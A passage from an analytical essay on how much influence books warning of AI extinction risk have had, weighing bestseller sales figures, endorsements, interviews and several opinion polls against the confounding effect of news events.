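*Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were both New York Times bestsellers, and the second reached number seven on the nonfiction list, but a bestseller can have fairly modest sales. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025) ranked Yudkowsky and Soares's book thirteenth in nonfiction in its first week. The book isn't in the top 25 of the following week's list, Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), which gives the number of copies sold.

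These lists put an upper limit on the book's early sales. David McCullough's *History Matters*, ninth in the first week, had sold 15,205 copies in all by the end of the second, 5,988 of them in that second week. It therefore sold at most 9,217 in the first week, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in thirteenth place, can't have sold more. In the second week, the book in 25th place sold 3,694 copies, so theirs can't have sold more than that either. Its total over the two weeks was therefore under 13,000 hardcovers, compared with 170,124 copies in one week for Kamala Harris's new book.

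The hardcover lists leave out e-books and audiobooks, which may matter more for a book with many readers in the technology industry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports early ranks of eighth in nonfiction on Apple Books and second in Britain, with average ratings of 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. High ratings show that buyers liked the book, but many of them probably agreed with it already, as the Harvard audience largely did. Reliable lifetime sales totals are hard to find both for these books and for the reassuring ones, so sales can't show which side has had more readers.

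Endorsements are easier to find than sales figures. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute quoted Elon Musk, who called *Superintelligence* "Worth reading", and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who thought every intelligent person should read it. People with very different views publicly supported Yudkowsky and Soares, including Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Endorsements can bring in readers, but they are a poor sign of agreement. Bill Gates, for instance, endorsed both Bostrom's book and Pinker's.

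Far more people hear an author than read the book. MIRI says that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares have had millions of views. If so, a trial that measured only the book's effect on its readers would miss most of its influence, since its main effect may have been to get Yudkowsky and Soares invited onto podcasts.

### Books, events and opinion polls

Opinion polls are a poor measure of the books' influence. Three of them asked whether people agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, as did 93% of the audience at Soares's talk in March 2026, before he began. These figures don't show how concern changed over time, because each poll surveyed a different group.

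| Date of poll | Books and events before it | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Superintelligence*; AlphaGo | Machine learning researchers | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| 2023 | ChatGPT; the extinction statement | 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment |
| July 2023 | ChatGPT; the extinction statement | 1,001 US voters | 70% agree with the statement |
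| 2024 | The first books written after ChatGPT | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% agree |
| March 2026 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; AI agents in wide use | 89 people at Soares's talk | 93% agree beforehand |

The two surveys of researchers are the best comparison in the table, and the median answer is 5% in both. The questions differed, and a median can stay the same even when many answers change. Still, there is no sign that the typical researcher became much more worried over those seven years, which included several alarming books and the release of ChatGPT.

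Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls up to 2025, about 60% of the general public said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share had held steady. Other polls they cite found concern falling or cautious optimism growing. They also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

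*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out about three weeks after that. If a poll had found more concern about AI in October 2025 than in July, Yudkowsky and Soares could have credited their book, a present-harms critic could have credited the reports of the suicide, and the poll could not have shown who was right. The same problem affects the whole period. Publishers commission more books about AI when AI is in the news, so public interest helps to cause the books as well as the other way round. Authors then discuss the latest incident on television, where their audience hears about the book and the incident at once.

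National polls also can't show whether the books persuaded their readers, because there are too few readers. Suppose a book sells 100,000 copies in the United States, which has about 260 million adults, and raises every buyer's estimate of the risk by ten percentage points, more than any of the studies above found on average. The national average would rise by 0.004 of a point, while a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Even if interviews had the same effect on ten million people, the average would rise by only 0.4 of a point, still too little for such a poll to detect.

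Books may matter more through a few readers with unusual influence, as *Superintelligence* did through Garfinkel. MIRI says several members of Congress told it that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a valuable impact on their thinking. It also says its conversations with policymakers became more productive over the year. These claims are hard to check. According to *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, many people in Congress and the executive branch who saw the book early declined to comment in public, often after praising it in private. Politicians are usually polite to people who have just given them a book, so private praise is much weaker evidence than a member citing the book to explain a vote.
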